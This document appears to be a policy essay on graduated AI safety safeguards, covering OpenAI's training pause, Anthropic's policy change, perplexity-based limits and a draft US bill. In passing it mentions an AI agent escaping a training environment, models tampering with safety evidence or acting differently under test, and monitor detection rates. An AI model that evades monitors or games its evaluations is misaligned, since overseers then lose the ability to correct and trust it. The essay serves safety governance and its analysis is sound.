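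On a skeptical reading, OpenAI avoided the halt. Training and tests that met the new security requirements continued throughout August, and smaller reinforcement learning runs went ahead while the largest one waited. Axios, comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, wrote that "neither is stopping". The timing of the formal decision also helped OpenAI. During August, it said only that it could not rule out Critical. It made the judgments that the model was Critical and that the safeguards were adequate itself, and it announced both in the same post, so Astra was never officially Critical without officially adequate safeguards.

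A more favorable reading is that OpenAI responded proportionately. The promised halt was meant to last only until the company had specified suitable protections, and OpenAI began to impose them within a day of seeing that it might need them. It stopped the work that lacked those protections and let the rest continue. Work already taking place in a secure, monitored environment posed less danger, and stopping it would have delayed the safety research that OpenAI was trying to move to those environments first. Acting on August 7 was also more cautious than waiting for confirmation, which took another 25 days. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supported this general approach, arguing that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than delay for a fixed period.

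The favorable reading explains OpenAI's actions better, since a company that only wanted to avoid a halt could have kept its doubts private or waited for more tests. It also fits the theory that institutions are more likely to carry out moderate measures than drastic ones. The Alaskan cod closure was also a partial stop that still allowed some bycatch, but a fixed number in federal regulations triggered it.

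The skeptical reading is stronger on whether the promise constrained the company. Without a published standard, nobody can show whether OpenAI waited long enough before releasing Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted in August that outsiders could not judge whether the new controls were adequate, because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the Hugging Face attack. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the pause a legitimate effort, but he expected market pressure and the difficulty of checking a model's alignment from inside the company to determine how long such efforts last.

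## Could AI levels have cheaper and finer steps near the top?

So far, developers have added safeguards that a single company could design and pay for. Higher levels require protection against national governments and eventually against the AI systems themselves. Developers do not yet know how to provide some of this protection, and a company that stopped work until it could might be the only one to stop. Smaller steps could spread out the burden, but AI shares only some of the features that make gradual responses work for banks and fish stocks.

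### Why the top steps are expensive

Some of the necessary safeguards do not exist yet, so nobody can say what they would cost. Anthropic admits in its July 2026 policy that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or what would then make it safe. The problem is worst for models that can automate AI research. By that stage, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind risk assessments and may be able to tamper with the evidence, so a developer would have to treat its own test results as suspect.

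Security against theft is better understood. Williams and Freund explain that SL4 on RAND's scale would protect model weights from state-level attackers. SL5 would protect them from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organizations. According to Anthropic, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and expected developers to need help from the national security community. Anthropic gives no price for either level.

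Much of the burden would probably come from slower work rather than from buying equipment. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough to stop any employee, including the chief executive, from getting around the company's rules on using its models. That would probably mean dividing staff into compartments and monitoring their work. ASL-3 does not require protection against insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

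The cost of top-level security also depends on what other developers do. Anthropic would base its security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible common safety regime, and companies inside the regime would not have to guard against each other. An agreement that included more of the likely attackers could therefore make top-level security cheaper for all its members.

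### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it argued mainly that AI safety is a collective-action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. The total danger comes from all frontier developers together. If one paused to build safeguards while the rest continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

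Suppose that five companies each contribute 2 percentage points to a 10 percent chance of disaster. A company that halts alone removes at most 2 points and falls behind the other four. If its customers and researchers move to a less careful rival, the total danger may not fall at all. If all five halt, they remove the whole 10 points, and none falls behind the others.

Williams and Freund report a second argument, that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, much as a taxpayer has a reason to report an income just below a tax threshold.

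Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to comply with, which would have let it keep its levels, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy. Any proposal for easier steps has to address the same concern, since a step may be easy to meet only because it requires too little.

### Was the change a retreat?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first, then warmed to it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause as promised and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They already doubted that Anthropic would have paused.

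They also describe a less visible change. The old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. If every company behaved the same way, standards could stay high under the old policy but low under the new one.

Williams and Freund report that many people had taken the promise to pause as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some trust its commitments less as a result. Both accept the collective-action argument, but they argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have prompted governments to act. The company would not achieve the same effect by reporting that the risk is unacceptable and then justifying the model's release anyway. The researchers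 also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

If only common rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing hard for them, and Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own argument required. A draft federal bill that the company circulated in October strengthened this criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. This makes the collective-action argument look more convenient for the company, though it does not refute it.

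Events since then suggest that a company can stop alone, at least in a limited way. In September, OpenAI responded to an AI agent's escape from a training environment by pausing both training and tests of its strongest models, a step that it says came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November. We can't tell from either case whether a company would stop developing AI for a year while its competitors continued.

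### What a ramp needs

A ramp would avoid sudden jumps in cost. It works best under three conditions:

- There is a gauge that moves gradually, so that managers can respond in time.
- The response comes in any amount, as a catch limit does.
- The response pushes the gauge back. A bank that sells new shares has a higher capital ratio, and a fish stock usually grows if boats catch less of it.

The condition that the response can vary in amount holds fairly well for AI. A developer can spend more or less on monitoring, admit more or fewer users, and train larger or smaller models.

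A gradual gauge is harder to find. Once models pass the quick tests of biological knowledge, the tests no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence but found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a smoother measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

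These scores are logarithms. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37 percent. A score of 0.8 corresponds to about 45 percent, and 0.69 to about 50 percent.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This measure is smooth enough to guide safeguards that tighten gradually, but the danger could now be growing seven times as fast as someone designing those safeguards in 2025 would have expected.

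The biggest difficulty is that AI safeguards do not reduce the capabilities that trigger them. A classifier that blocks dangerous answers does not change what the model knows, so the developer cannot remove the classifier later the way a regulator lifts restrictions on a bank that has recovered. Duties therefore accumulate as models improve, although their costs can fall, as the cost of Anthropic's classifiers did.

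A developer can get around this by measuring the danger that remains after the safeguards instead of the capability itself.

| Gauge | Does it move gradually? | Can a response push it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mostly, but much faster since early 2026 | No; stopping the initial training of new models only holds it still |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Probably, but it is hard to measure | Yes, if the developer lets AI do less of the research, though the ability remains |
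| Share of jailbreak attempts that succeed | It can jump when someone finds a new method | Yes, through better classifiers and quick repairs |
| Share of planted misbehavior that monitors miss | It can jump when a new model arrives | Yes, through more or better monitoring |

Researchers can measure how well monitors work by instructing a model to misbehave secretly and counting how often the monitors notice. If the monitors miss too much, the developer can add more and measure again. This is the closest AI equivalent to a fishery manager lowering the catch and waiting for the next survey.

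A limit on jailbreaks or missed misbehavior would still have to tighten as models became more capable. If a new model doubles the chance that a successful jailbreak leads to a working weapon, the developer must halve the success rate of jailbreaks to keep the expected harm the same. Test results may also become less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it.

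### Candidates for finer steps

Monitoring is the easiest response to scale. OpenAI already uses about 20 percent as much computing power to monitor its Astra model's tool use as the tool use itself requires, and a rule could raise that share as models become more dangerous. But using more computing power does not guarantee catching more misbehavior. Suppose one monitor misses 20 percent of planted misbehavior. Adding a second, equally good monitor would reduce this to 4 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but would not help if they missed the same things. A rule should therefore set a minimum detection rate as well as a minimum share of computing power.

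Developers can also widen access in stages, from a few testers to trusted organizations and then to everyone. Anthropic already does something similar by offering the same model with different safeguards to different users. Each stage brings in some revenue and lets the company find problems while few people can cause harm. Staging protects less against theft or a model that misbehaves inside the company, since both can happen before any outsider has access.

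Slower scaling addresses those dangers by delaying the next model. The obvious method is to limit computing power, but more efficient algorithms weaken such a limit. In Anthropic's example of a ninefold yearly gain, freezing computing power would still leave a threefold gain from better algorithms. Two years at that rate would equal one year at the old rate, so the freeze would only halve the pace. It might slow progress somewhat more in practice, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms.

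Earlier thresholds with lighter duties would help a developer prepare. For automated research, Anthropic says "it may be sensible" to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. Google's Tracked Capability Levels already do something like this for other dangers. Anthropic's recommendation on sabotage by AI systems also becomes more demanding as the threat grows. When sabotage first becomes plausible, the safety argument can be simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, developers would probably have to add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

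Some useful duties cost very little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, or require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Outsiders could check either commitment more easily than they could judge the strength of a safety argument.

### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule shows how these responses might fit together for automated AI research. All its numbers are invented except the speed-up of 2, which is Anthropic's own threshold of a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

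Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on computing power for AI agents that do its research. It releases one major model a year, and each week of delay before general release costs it $100 million in revenue. Without any limit, the computing power used in its largest training run would quadruple each year.

| Speed-up from AI | Spending on monitoring, as a share of agents' computing cost | Weeks with trusted users only | Yearly cost of monitoring and delay | Allowed growth in largest training run |
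|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 1 | $0.5 billion | No limit |
| 1.5 | 20% | 4 | $1.2 billion | Threefold a year |
| 1.75 | 30% | 8 | $2.0 billion | Twofold a year |
| 2 | 40% | 12 | $2.8 billion | None until outside reviewers accept a safety case |

At a speed-up of 1.5, for example, monitoring costs 20 percent of $4 billion, or $800 million, and a four-week delay costs $400 million. If the only response were a halt at a speed-up of 2, the developer would have no obligations at 1.75 and would have to stop soon afterward, with no experience of the safeguards it needed to resume.

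The monitoring share could rise continuously between the rows, by 4 percentage points for each 0.1 of speed-up. A developer that falsely reported 1.45 instead of 1.55 would then save $160 million on monitoring. But the delay and the training limit would still change in steps, so the same false report would save another $300 million by shortening the delay from four weeks to one, and would remove the training limit. Making only the monitoring share continuous would therefore do little to prevent evasion.

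Measurement is the schedule's weakest point. Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticized. If the true figure could be 0.25 higher or lower than the estimate, nobody can reliably tell which row applies. The rule could require the developer to act on the highest plausible figure. A developer with an estimate of 1.5 would then have to follow the row for 1.75, which would cost an extra $800 million a year. It could save that money by measuring more accurately, so it would no longer have the usual incentive to keep the measurement vague.

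The table also leaves out what is probably the largest drawback, falling behind competitors. If a developer and a rival start with training runs of the same size, and the developer can only triple its largest run each year while the rival quadruples its own, the rival's run will be a third larger after one year and 78 percent larger after two. Under the twofold limit, the rival's run will be four times as large after two years. A company could plausibly adopt the monitoring and staged access unilaterally, but it has a strong reason to refuse the training limits unless its competitors accept them too.

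### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits of this kind. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's Pachocki asking developers to agree on a first limit that they will not cross until they achieve a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. He hopes further limits will follow.

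Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) becomes relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

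This is a series of halts rather than a ramp, since a developer would change nothing until it reached a limit and then have to stop. But the conditions for restarting make it more useful than the halt in OpenAI's current framework. A shared milestone would come before the limit and apply to every company, while under the current framework OpenAI can write its own standard after it stops. Sharing the limit would also reduce how much a company loses to competitors by stopping.

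Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say in its proposal where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. Pachocki expects new and transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he expects today's methods of checking whether models are aligned to work less well there. Scores would fall from 0.8 to 0.70 in about eight months at the recent pace, compared with four and a half years at the old pace. OpenAI's newest models are already below 0.8, so a limit near 0.70 would leave little time to negotiate.

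Perplexity also has several weaknesses as a trigger:

**Different companies' scores are not directly comparable.** Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total error of 1,040. A model that divides the document into 1,300 tokens scores 0.8, while one that divides it into 1,950 scores 0.53 and seems much closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct, presumably by dividing the total error by the length of the text. Developers would also need a common test document, because OpenAI is unlikely to give its competitors the private code behind its published scores.

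**A developer could raise its score deliberately.** In a reply to the post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could make a model worse at predicting the test text without much harm to the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy to do on purpose, but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate.

**Models can improve without a better perplexity score.** Perplexity measures a model before the later training that teaches it to reason and act. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best models overall (margin of error 35 to 75 percent). If this held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure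 that it would hold, especially if the limit led developers to put all their effort into later training.

**Research would continue during a halt.** Stein-Perlman also objects that a company stopped at the limit could keep discovering better methods, then advance suddenly when the limit ended. He would rather limit computing power or, failing that, delay deployment.

Still, perplexity has advantages over computing power as a measure of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a commentator who prefers it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A perplexity limit would catch those gains, which a computing limit would miss. Combining the two limits with direct tests of monitoring would make evasion harder. Pachocki's suggestion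 of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" allows for this.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

A law could impose limits without waiting for every company to agree. US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have drafted the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Targeted News Service reports that the sponsors released draft text on December 2.

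*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes one bill as the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use.

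A limit on growth would be more gradual than anything in the developers' own frameworks, because the government could tighten it a little at a time without ordering anyone to stop. It would also solve part of the collective-action problem. Because the limit would bind every company under US law, each would have less reason to fear that being careful would make it fall behind the others. The limit could not by itself bind developers in China.

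However, the clause gives CAISI a power without specifying a response: it sets no maximum rate, no trigger for action, and no rule on whether to measure capabilities or inputs. A limit on inputs would be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms would gradually weaken it. A limit on capabilities would track the danger more closely if CAISI could measure them well enough to defend its figures in a dispute.

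Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would almost immediately get the emergency power to halt models, while most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, the government would have the all-or-nothing response without most of the smaller ones that might make it unnecessary. If the recent pace continued for those 18 months, OpenAI's perplexity score would fall by another 0.23, roughly as much as it has fallen since GPT-3.5.

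### Could finer steps keep up?

Capabilities may jump several steps at once. If limits on perplexity were 0.05 apart, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at its old pace, but would take about four months at its recent pace. If it trained a new base model every six months, each would improve on the last by about 0.08 and pass one or two limits. A rule that required safeguards only after test results would then always be late.

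Developers can reduce this problem by acting on forecasts. They can often predict a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so a rule could require them to prepare, before training starts, for the highest step the finished model might reach. But even an accurate perplexity forecast does not show how dangerous the model will be. Pachocki admits that he does not know which capabilities will appear in the range he is worried about, or whether developers are testing for them. Developers can still use the forecast to judge when to expect a surprise, and a cautious rule would leave a wider margin in that range.

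Some safeguards are also hard to divide. A partial defense against a government's hackers may not stop any government, and a developer cannot undo the theft of its weights. Intermediate security is useful mainly when it stops a different kind of attacker, as Google's level 2+ is meant to do with insiders and criminal groups. A developer can still build defenses against governments in stages. For example, a rule could set deadlines for isolating networks and restricting access, as long as the whole system was ready before the company trained a model that needed it. This would spread out the spending and reveal delays early.

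The hardest objection is that a developer could comply with the easy steps indefinitely while building more dangerous models. In the illustrative schedule, it could pay $2 billion a year and follow every rule at a speed-up of 1.75. The final step only helps if outside reviewers will reject a weak safety case. Stein-Perlman doubts that strong evidence that resuming is safe will soon be obtainable, even if it is safe. If he is right, honest reviewers would have to keep refusing, and the last step would again be a halt with no clear end. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers agree on rules.

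Smaller steps are easier to defend if they include tests that a developer can fail. At a speed-up of 1.5, for example, a rule might require monitors to catch 95 percent of planted misbehavior in a test run by outsiders. A company that spent the required 20 percent but caught only 80 percent of the misbehavior could not train a larger model until it improved. Outsiders may soon be available to run such tests. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.
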